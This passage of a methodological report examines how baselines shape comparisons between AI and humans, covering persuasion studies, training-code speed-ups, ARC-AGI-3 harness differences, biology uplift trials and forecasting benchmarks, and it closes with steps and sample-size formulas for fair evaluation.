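| 56 elite debaters | Chose the topics, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
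| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Everyone except the random workers also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters included four world champions. During coaching, the debaters could chat with the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

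AI's effect was about 13 points in all these comparisons, so it was 2.7 times as persuasive as random online workers but only about 1.6 times as persuasive as elite debaters. A study that tested only the random workers would have correctly found that AI was more persuasive than humans, but it would have greatly overstated the lead. The leads in the table aren't all estimated in the same way. The 4.1-point lead compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own study, and measured the same way, the uncoached debaters were 6.0 points behind. Coaching may have helped, but the debaters' improvement of about one point could easily be due to chance.

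A few people could still have been more persuasive than AI, even though the average person was less so. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated each persuader's effect in the studies of online workers and debaters. None of the 318 estimates exceeded AI's, and the highest was 4.0 points below it. This is strong evidence that AI was more persuasive than each of the people tested.

The text format gave the AI a large advantage, because it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points. The interval, from −1.7 to 1.6, is narrow enough to count as a near tie. The AI also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

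The right version of the AI to test depends on the claim. A campaign choosing between paid staff and a chatbot would use the chatbot at full speed, so the unrestricted AI is the right comparison. But the results don't support the claim that AI argues better than a champion debater when both have the same time and word limits.

The canvassers may be a weaker baseline than their experience suggests. They had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but canvassers usually speak to people, and a text chat removes their voice and presence. They did no better than the tournament's top performers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that other groups, such as experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, might do better against AI.

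A separate test with canvassers measured real donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The paper describes AI as more than three times as effective. As in the biology trials, this ratio is less certain than the difference, which is 14.7 pence with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The canvassers' own effect could plausibly have been as small as 1.5 pence or as large as 11.6 pence. With the same difference, the ratio would be almost 11 in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

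Much of AI's advantage was also temporary. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points and its lead over people to 1.5 points. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Speed-ups over a supplied program

Some capability tests measure improvement over a starting point instead of success or failure. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

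A speed-up is the supplied program's running time divided by the final program's, so it depends on how slow the supplied program was. In the invented example below, the AI's final program always runs in 10 seconds.

| Supplied program | Its running time | Speed-up to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 520 seconds | 52 times |
| After someone has made it 4 times faster | 130 seconds | 13 times |
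| Nearly as fast as possible | 20 seconds | 2 times |

Anthropic itself warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, and that readers should not treat it as a real-world training speed-up. A company whose training code is already well optimised might gain very little from the same model.

A human reference on the same task removes most of this problem. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast. Dividing one speed-up by the other cancels the starting time:

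(start ÷ AI's time) ÷ (start ÷ person's time) = person's time ÷ AI's time

Dividing 52 by 4 gives 13, so Mythos Preview's program would run about 13 times as fast as the researcher's. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4's program would have run at three quarters of the speed of the researcher's. AI therefore went from below the human reference to well above it in under a year, which readers couldn't tell from the rise from 3 to 52 alone.

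The human reference describes only what a person can do in four to eight hours. Someone with a month might make the program much faster, and the ratio of 13 would shrink. This limit doesn't affect the comparison between models. Both started from the same program, so Mythos Preview's final program was about 17 times as fast as Claude Opus 4's.

### Comparing AI with people at their worst moments

The choice of human examples can also weaken a baseline, even when the people are experts. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone in a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. One of the models, Mythos Preview, won 64% of the time.

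These moments were selected because the researchers had chosen poorly. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If 20% was Mythos Preview's rate on such moments, it would win more than half overall only if researchers had chosen poorly in at least 68% of all moments. Anthropic acknowledges that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison with human judgment and uses it mainly to track progress between models. A fixed set of difficult moments works well for that purpose.

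A comparison can also understate human performance by giving people less time than the AI. In another Anthropic test, AI agents worked on a safety problem in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many hours. The comparison is reasonable for a laboratory that can run many agents cheaply, but it doesn't show that an agent makes more progress per hour than a person.

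### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The AI's set-up can change a score more than the choice of human baseline does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games in which players have to work out the rules and goals without instructions. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects the model to the test) and 99.9% with another.

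ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the difference is mainly in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses memory features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so the model can continue working from them.

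| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, so the 37-point gap between them isn't due to the harness alone. At equal settings, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. Higher spending doesn't explain the higher scores either, since the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

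ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. Astra's 62.7% can therefore be compared with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on it. The 99.9% is Astra's score with the features its developer built for it, and can be compared with other models' scores with their own developers' features.

The most widely reported comparison mixed the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%, which is true only with the Provider Adapter.

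OpenAI had reported five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when the harness kept its reasoning and compressed long conversations. Astra's lead over Sol was 92 points in the mismatched comparison, but 55 with both models on the Standard harness. If the same tripling applied to Sol's 7.8%, Sol would have scored about 23%, and Astra's lead with both models using the two settings would have been about 77 points.

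Human players remember earlier turns without writing notes, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to human conditions than the Standard harness. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, a requirement that is reasonable but stricter than what people face. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third set-up, where the model could write and run its own code. It treats that result as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

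The human baseline is modest. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that Astra plays more efficiently than a typical successful player, but not that it beats the best players. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve all of the games describes people collectively, and doesn't mean that a typical participant solved every one.

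### Failures that come from the set-up

Failure on a task is weaker evidence about what a model can do than success is, because the evaluators may have set the model up badly. This matters especially in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score can make a model look safe to release. If a developer had set a threshold for concern at 80% on a test like ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have stayed below it at every effort setting with the Standard harness and reached it at every setting with the Provider Adapter.

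METR's time horizons may be too short for this reason. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks developing the set-up for each of two models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran all the others with the same scaffolds and at most minor changes. They could also have spent much more on computation, since over 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. Kwa and colleagues call their results a reasonable lower bound on what the models can do. The contractors' unfamiliarity with the code has the opposite effect, lengthening the horizons, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

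Changing the testing software can affect the results. When METR replaced its own system, Vivaria, with Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6.0 under Inspect, and o3's was 94 and 78. Both models scored significantly better under Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. METR found no significant difference for the other three. Comparing GPT-4o under Vivaria with a new model under Inspect would therefore understate the progress between them.

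Safeguards can also produce misleading failures. A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question gets the same score as one that can't answer it, although a user who gets past the refusals would learn much more from the first. McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers of a developer's report often can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits, weak elicitation or active safeguards. In their STREAM standard, they therefore ask developers to report the exact model version they tested, which safeguards were on, and their elicitation methods.

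Under STREAM, a developer should also report similar details about any human baseline: who the people were, how it recruited them, how their test differed from the AI's, and how it elicited their performance. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models from spring 2025 against this standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

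## Which lessons from forecasting do not carry over

Strong baselines are unusually easy to find in forecasting. Everyone can answer the same questions, outcomes show who was right, a market often provides a good rival forecast for free, and evaluators can adjust for question difficulty afterwards. Uplift trials and capability tests have only partial substitutes for these, so some rules that work well in forecasting fail there. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether forecasting's rules for baselines work elsewhere, so the case for or against each rule rests on how the studies are designed rather than on measurement.

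| Feature of forecasting | In an uplift trial | In a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers the same questions | Random assignment balances the groups on average | People and AI do the same tasks, but under different conditions |
| Events settle the score | Graders score a stand-in for the outcome that matters | Graders or software score a stand-in |
| The market price is nearly free | A control arm costs about as much as the AI arm | Evaluators pay skilled people, often for only some of the tasks |
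| Evaluators adjust for difficulty afterwards | Little connects one trial's difficulty to another's | Human completion times measure difficulty |

### Shared questions and a free rival

Shared questions let evaluators learn more from a small sample. If each forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of σ across questions, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of ρ, then

Variance of the average difference over n shared questions = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

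If two forecasters answer separate questions, the correlation between their scores (ρ) is zero. If they answer the same questions and the correlation is 0.9, 100 shared questions are as informative for comparing them as 1,000 separate questions each. A trial that compares two groups of people loses this advantage, and having everyone do the same task twice, with and without AI, would mix the effect of AI with the effect of practice. Capability tests keep more of the advantage, because a model and a person can attempt the same task.

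Capability tests are also easier than trials to repeat when a new model comes out, because a trial needs new participants. One of the specialists told Paskov and colleagues that a trial is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run."

Expert judgment is a poor substitute for a control arm. Before the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict its success rates (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table shows what would have happened if the trial had used a forecast instead of a control group.

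| Source of the success rate without AI | Rate without AI | AI group's 5.2% divided by that rate |
|---|---|---|
| The trial's control group | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 0.65 |
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 0.43 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 0.17 |

With the virologists' forecast as the baseline, AI would seem to have cut the success rate by 83%. The control group's rate is uncertain because only five of its 76 people succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 15%. The overall median forecast of 12% is within that range, but the virologists' 30% is not.

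### When no event settles the score

Researchers can score an election forecast against the result the user wanted to know, but a biology trial measures performance on practice tasks rather than the attacks governments care about. Researchers also have to limit a trial to a few ways of causing harm, and a specialist quoted by Paskov and colleagues warns that finding no uplift on one doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

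Parry and colleagues used judgment to bridge this gap. They asked respondents to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage, given different results from a repeat of the trial. The median answer was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. So the respondents thought a fivefold rise in laboratory success would slightly more than double the risk.

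Outbreaks this rare don't happen often enough for anyone to check the forecasts against them within a useful time. An annual risk of 0.3% means one outbreak about every 330 years on average, and a risk of 0.7% means one about every 140.

### The strongest baseline can be the wrong one

"Use the strongest baseline" is a good rule for comparing methods, but it can misstate uplift when few people have access to the strongest alternative. Suppose novices succeed at a task 10% of the time with the internet, 30% with a chatbot and 45% with an experienced tutor. Compared with the tutor, the chatbot lowers success by 15 percentage points. If one person in ten has a tutor and keeps using them, while everyone else would otherwise use the internet, then access to the chatbot raises the whole group's success rate by

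0.9 × (30 − 10) + 0.1 × (45 − 45) = 18 points

An evaluator who insisted on the strongest baseline would report that AI made people less capable, even though it had tripled the success rate of nine people in ten. A weak baseline can be just as wrong, since a control group of novices with only internet access would provide little evidence of what AI adds to a well-funded team of experts.

The main difficulty is finding out what the target group would do without AI. In studies of misuse, researchers can't recruit the people they worry about, so they use students or professionals whose motives and resources differ. The specialists interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest stating which tool or way of working AI would replace, and agreeing on standard sets of tools for control groups in common settings. Standard sets would make trials easier to compare, though they could still differ from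 what a particular group would use.

### Old baselines and changing people

ForecastBench can still compare new systems with its 2024 panel because market prices link the two periods, although the Forecasting Research Institute warns that the link weakens over time. Uplift trials have no such link, and AI tools and the people using them change. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little from AI today but much more after six months of learning to use it.

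The invented success rates below show the problem. The 2027 participants are better with AI than the 2025 participants were, but worse without it.

| Participants | No AI | 2025 model | 2027 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited in 2025 | 10% | 18% | – |
| Recruited in 2027 | 7% | 24% | 30% |

Uplift rose from 8 points in 2025 to 23 points in 2027. Only 6 of the 15 extra points come from the better model, because the 2027 participants would gain 17 points from the old one. Reusing the 2025 control group would put 2027 uplift at 20 points, a small underestimate. But if better search tools had raised the 2027 control rate to 15%, the true uplift would be 15 points and the old control group would overstate it by a third. Working out the correction would require recruiting new people to work without AI, which is most of the cost of a new control arm.

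Separating the model's effect from the users' effect also requires the old model, which may no longer exist in the same form. One research team found that a public model refused more requests after an update, and that they could no longer access the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers give researchers access to fixed versions.

Old human baselines work better in capability tests than in forecasting, since the tasks stay the same and evaluators mainly want to compare models. They can still compare models against the time a person needed without AI in 2025. But that time is misleading as an estimate of how long the same job takes today, because the person would probably now use AI.

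### When caution means assuming more skill

A cautious buyer of forecasts assumes that a system has no skill until there is good evidence of it. In safety testing the costly error is to miss a dangerous capability, so caution points the other way. Let p be the probability that a model has the capability, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Treating the model as dangerous has the lower expected cost when

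p > F/(F + M)

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the evaluator should act at a probability of just 1%.

An ordinary significance test limits false alarms to 5% but sets no limit on misses. Hong and colleagues' trial had about a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success. A safety evaluator can reverse the burden of proof by naming the largest acceptable uplift in advance and asking whether the trial rules out anything larger. If the limit were a doubling of the success rate, the trial could not show that the models stayed within it, even though it found no significant uplift, because the intervals for its main outcome and for all its tasks together both reach 2.62. If the limit were a tripling, the trial would show that the models stayed within it on those tasks.

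The usual safeguards against exaggerated claims can also make uplift studies understate a model's dangers. A strong baseline helps prevent overstated forecasting skill, but a strong control group makes measured uplift smaller, so the model looks safer. Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false discoveries but makes real dangers harder to detect. Weak elicitation also leads studies to understate danger.

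Assuming the worst can also do harm. Paskov and colleagues warn that poorly founded studies can lead to needless obligations as well as false confidence. Respondents to Parry and colleagues' survey overestimated the danger, predicting a much higher success rate with AI than the trial found. The formula accounts for the harm of excess caution through F. If blocking a useful model were as harmful as releasing a dangerous one, the evaluator should act only when the danger was more likely than not.

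### Rules that do carry over

Equal effort matters in all three fields. In a trial, it means comparable training, pay and time for both groups. In a capability test, it means working as hard to motivate the people as to set up the model. Safety evaluators who want to know the most a model can do should put more effort into the model without reducing the effort they put into the human baseline.

Naming the baseline in advance also carries over. A researcher who can choose among three defensible baselines after seeing the results has up to a 14% chance of finding a false gain at the 5% level if the comparisons are independent, and somewhat less if they overlap. Parry and colleagues also asked respondents, before the results were in, how different outcomes would change their estimates of risk, which makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result afterwards.

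Correction for many attempts carries over to capability tests, but there it should remove only the luck in the best prompt's score. The real improvement should stay in the result, because a determined user could find the same prompt. A safety evaluator must also account for the chance of missing a dangerous ability. If a model has five such abilities and the test for each has an independent 80% chance of detecting it, the evaluator has a 67% chance of missing at least one.

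### Conditional questions

Even within forecasting, success on ordinary questions may not carry over to the questions decision-makers ask. Telling the Future argues that a single probability is of limited use to them, because they also need to know what would make the outcome more or less likely. They therefore need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if the opposition wins an election.

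Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they partly misunderstood the task. The institute doesn't seem to have published this test, so the size of the gap is unclear. Its experts expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

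A correct conditional forecast can still mislead someone who wants to know the effect of a decision. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election, and the winner has no effect on it. If the economy is weak, the opposition has an 80% chance of winning and a recession has a 60% chance of following. If it is strong, those chances are 30% and 10%. The chance of a recession is then 46% if the opposition wins and 21% if it loses, but if the winner were chosen at random, the chance would be 35% either way. Estimates of uplift have the same problem when they compare people who chose to use AI with people who didn't.

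Knowing about a change can help a model that still forecasts badly. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reloaded saved games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete, and replayed them with one thing changed, which is impossible with real history. In two pilots, the change was a new government for one civilization or a gift of 500 gold. All nine models forecast the altered game better when they knew about the change than when they didn't. But in a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.169 on ordinary forecasts to 0.360 after the change of government, much worse than always answering 50%. It scored 0.165 with a meaningless condition, so the wording alone didn't cause the worse score. The altered game may have been harder to predict.

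Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, used the same game to test how well models predict the size of an effect. Their measure is

Capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the real effects)

A prediction that a change will have no effect scores zero. If the change adds 10 gold and a model predicts 25, the model scores −0.5. In the benchmark's main setting, all eleven models beat a simple trend when forecasting ordinary quantities, but none beat a prediction of no effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 in that setting and +0.13 with tools and a manual on how the game works, so some of the failure came from missing knowledge and a weak set-up.

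### Good forecasters as advisers

The same benchmark comes closest to testing whether forecasting skill turns into uplift, although the advice went to an AI agent rather than a person. Li, Yu and colleagues had four models advise the agent in 36 games, then compared the resulting plans with ones the agent had revised by itself. The percentages below show how much of the gap between a weak reference score and an estimated ceiling each model closed.

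| Adviser | Ordinary forecasts | Inferring hidden facts | Predicting the effects of changes | Gain in game score over self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | −0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | +1.40 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | +0.19 |

Kimi K3 was the best forecaster but also the only adviser with a negative average gain. Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that useful advice depends more on inferring hidden facts and predicting effects than on forecasting skill. The evidence on predicting effects is mixed, because Sol gave the most useful advice but had the lowest score for predicting effects. Four advisers are also too few to establish which skill matters. Still, the results show that an adviser's forecasting rank can be a poor guide to how useful its advice will be.

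The baseline may matter here too. In a longer test, Kimi K3's advice raised the agent's average score over playing without an adviser. Self-review is a harder baseline because it gives the agent a second look at its plan, though the two tests also differed in length and design.

### Long-range questions

ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but Good Judgment pointed out in April 2026 that only a fraction of its questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Games provide long-range outcomes sooner. In Lee and colleagues' unaltered games, nine models averaged a Brier score of 0.205 when forecasting 30 turns ahead and 0.264 when forecasting 210 turns ahead, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always forecasting 50%.

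More capable models may make worse long-range forecasts. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for a range of possible values instead of one probability. For forecasts about games of Freeciv, the rank correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models still did better.

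The signs differ because the score on a yes-or-no question can miss a huge error. Suppose two forecasters both give a 60% chance that cases of a disease will exceed 1,000, and the real number is 500. Their Brier scores are identical, even if one thought there was a 10% chance of more than 10,000 cases and the other a 10% chance of more than a million. A score for the whole range penalises the second forecaster far more. The stronger models tended to extrapolate rapid growth too far, so their high estimates were much too high when the growth stopped.

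Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but they had selected those series because the trend broke. Their measles data are better evidence because they include every usable season from 1928 to 1962. The correlation in the measles data fell from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks. The models received only unlabelled numbers, which real forecasters rarely have to work with. Telling the models the subject reversed the pattern for COVID-19 and weakened it for measles, but made no difference for hyperinflation.

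A good forecasting record in other fields may not carry over to AI progress either. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts see this as one large error repeated across related questions. Twenty questions whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones, so a run of misses is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems.

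Evaluators lack both outcomes and a good market price for questions that resolve decades from now, since few traders will wait 50 years to be paid. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* proposes drawing out experts' reasoning where markets can't produce decent forecasts. *Conditional trees* describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to find questions that resolve sooner and whose answers would change forecasts about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters' answers implied that the new questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. That figure comes from the forecasters' own conditional probabilities, so it shows which questions would change their minds but not whether their forecasts for 2100 are accurate. An AI system using the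 method would also need to be good at conditional forecasting.

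## How to choose and report a fair baseline

Evaluators can avoid most unfair comparisons by following seven steps, most of which come before they collect any results:

1. State the decision that the result will inform.
2. Pick the comparison that matches it, which is usually whatever the decision-maker would do otherwise.
3. Add one simple baseline and one strong one.
4. Fix the tuning, information and computation that each side will get.
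5. Choose prompts and settings on data that the final test doesn't use.
6. Measure human baselines at the same time as the system.
7. Report each side's raw score as well as the gap.

Starting with the decision a study is meant to inform prevents it from measuring the wrong thing. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often fail to distinguish how well users can do a task with AI now from how well they could do it after a few more years of practice. A company buying licences for this year needs to know how much its current staff would gain, whereas a developer about to release model weights, which cannot be recalled, needs to know what practised users could do. The developer's study should therefore give participants much more training.

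Current practice is usually the matching comparison, but it can be so poor that almost anything would improve on it. The simple and strong baselines help readers judge how much such a gain means, and neither requires recruiting people. The simple baseline can be the base rate from earlier questions, and the strong one can be a plain model given the same amount of compute or, if the system sees a market price, the score from copying that price.

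Researchers can show that both sides of a comparison got equal effort by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same four budgets for prompt search, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. Tokens are easier to check than hours of work, which had almost no correlation with scores among Metaculus's bot makers. Token counts don't measure the quality of a researcher's ideas, so it also helps to log every setting tried on each side. Both sides should also have the same information cut-off time and search tools, and either both or neither should see the market price.

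Choosing settings on a separate set of questions protects against the winner's curse, but those questions can't be used in the final test. A team that tunes on 200 of its 500 questions has 300 left for the comparison.

Raw scores matter because the same gap can be a small or large share of the baseline's error. A fall in Brier score from 0.25 to 0.23 removes 8% of the error, while a fall from 0.08 to 0.06 removes 25%. A reader who knows only that the gap was 0.02 can't tell these cases apart, or compare either system with a baseline of their own.

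### How many questions a comparison needs

A strong baseline usually leaves a smaller gap, which takes more questions to detect. If two forecasters answer the same questions, the number needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² = 7.84 × (s/d)²

Here d is the true gap between the two forecasters' average Brier scores, and s is the paired spread, the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between their scores. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the test's power). The table uses s = 0.10.

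| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed at 5% significance | Questions needed at 0.5% significance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 32 | 54 |
| 0.02 | 196 | 330 |
| 0.01 | 784 | 1,330 |
| 0.005 | 3,136 | 5,330 |

The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap one tenth as large takes 100 times as many questions. The last column uses the stricter threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about AI's effects on people. This threshold raises the number of questions by about 70%.

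These figures are approximations that assume the questions are independent. The figure of eight questions is too low, and a standard t-test would need about ten. If related questions come in groups of m, and differences within a group have a correlation of r, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With eight questions per topic and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 2.4, so detecting a gap of 0.01 would take about 1,880 questions instead of 784.

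The spread of the score differences also depends on how closely the two forecasters' scores are correlated. If each forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of 0.22, a correlation of 0.9 gives a spread of about 0.10. A correlation of 0.6 doubles that spread, so detecting the same gap takes four times as many questions. A system's scores may correlate more with those of a plain version of the same model than with people's, in which case the comparison with the plain model would need fewer questions to detect a gap of the same size.

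Yuan and colleagues' lead of 0.0042 over the average of ten runs shows how many questions it can take to detect a small difference. If their p-value was two-sided, the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 0.13, and an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.0042 would require roughly 7,900 questions, five times as many as they had.

A smaller test can exaggerate the gain. With 100 questions and a spread of 0.10, a measured gap must be at least 0.0196 to count as significant. If the true gap is 0.01, the test has about a 17% chance of detecting it, and any significant gap in the right direction will be at least 1.96 times the true size. Claiming a tie also takes a larger test, since about 860 questions are needed to show that two equally good forecasters are within 0.01 of each other.

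Trials that put different people in each group can't use this pairing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when earlier studies give no better guide. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power at the paper's stricter threshold takes about 170 to 300 people per group. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants in total. Split evenly between two groups, that is 55 per group, about a third of the 170 needed at the low end.

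### A forecasting assistant in three arms

Suppose a relief agency's analysts work without AI to forecast events such as port closures and rises in food prices. The agency is considering an assistant that searches the news, runs a language model ten times and combines the answers. A much cheaper option is to give the analysts the same model in a plain chat window that has the same news search but gives one answer at a time.

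The agency tests both options on 600 questions. Analysts in three arms answer each question by the same deadline, using no AI, the plain model or the full system. The agency randomly reassigns analysts to arms for each question. The results below are invented and assume a paired spread of 0.10 and independent questions.

| Comparison | Brier scores | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI and plain model | 0.200 and 0.175 | 0.025 | 0.017 to 0.033 |
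| Plain model and full system | 0.175 and 0.168 | 0.007 | −0.001 to 0.015 |
| No AI and full system | 0.200 and 0.168 | 0.032 | 0.024 to 0.040 |

Comparing no AI with the plain model shows what analysts gain from basic AI access. Comparing the plain model with the full system shows what the repeated runs and the method of combining them add, because both arms use the same model and search. For an agency that would otherwise use no AI, comparing no AI with the full system gives the total effect of buying the assistant.

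The assistant's seller could truthfully advertise a 16% cut in error. But the plain model provides 78% of that improvement, so an agency that already had the plain model would cut its error by only about 4% by switching to the assistant. Even that gain is uncertain, because the interval includes zero, and a study would need 1,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.007. The agency has good evidence for giving its analysts some AI, but not yet for paying much more for the assistant.

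If the agency had run only the no-AI and full-system arms, it would have found the 0.032 gain and might have bought the expensive product. Leaving out the no-AI arm can be worse. If the plain model had confused the analysts and raised their score to 0.215, a full system that scored 0.199 would have beaten the plain model by 0.016 while barely improving on analysts working alone.

The agency can also score baselines that need no analysts. Suppose the base rate from earlier years scores 0.215, and the average of ten runs of the plain model scores 0.172. The unaided analysts then have some skill, but the model average does nearly as well as analysts with the full system. The agency might learn more from testing how its analysts should use that average than from running a larger trial of the assistant.

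If analysts move between arms, someone who picks up a useful habit from the AI may carry it into questions they answer alone, which would shrink the measured gains. Keeping each analyst in one arm avoids this problem, but then adding questions doesn't average out differences between the people in each arm, so the agency would need more analysts as well as more questions.

### What existing standards require

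No existing standard covers the whole procedure, but two standards and a set of interviews cover parts of it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) contains 33 guidelines for planning and reporting trials. STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) has 28 criteria for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. The interviews, by Paskov and colleagues (March 2026), produced proposals from 16 practitioners.

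All of these sources recommend that evaluators identify the comparison. Guideline 25 in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires researchers to specify and justify the control condition, which can be no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool or standard practice. Guideline 19 requires them to state the comparison in the study's title. The practitioners' proposal to name what AI would replace has the same aim. STREAM allows evaluators to leave out a human baseline because of legal limits or high costs, or because models already far exceed experts on the task.

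The practitioners want the comparison to match the decision, but none of the documents gives a rule for matching them. Guideline 14 recommends giving the control group the same interface as the AI group, with the AI features disabled, to isolate the effect of the AI. But people may work worse in an unfamiliar program with its main feature missing than with their usual tools, so standard practice would be a better control for a company deciding whether to buy the program.

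The requirements for treating both groups alike are more detailed. Guideline 18 calls for the same scoring rules in every group, and guideline 13 calls for objective records of who used AI. The paper also warns that control participants may become discouraged, which inflates the measured benefit of AI, or work harder to prove they don't need AI, which reduces the measured benefit. Some practitioners proposed an "amnesty" period after the study, when control participants could admit without penalty that they had secretly used AI, and researchers could exclude their data.

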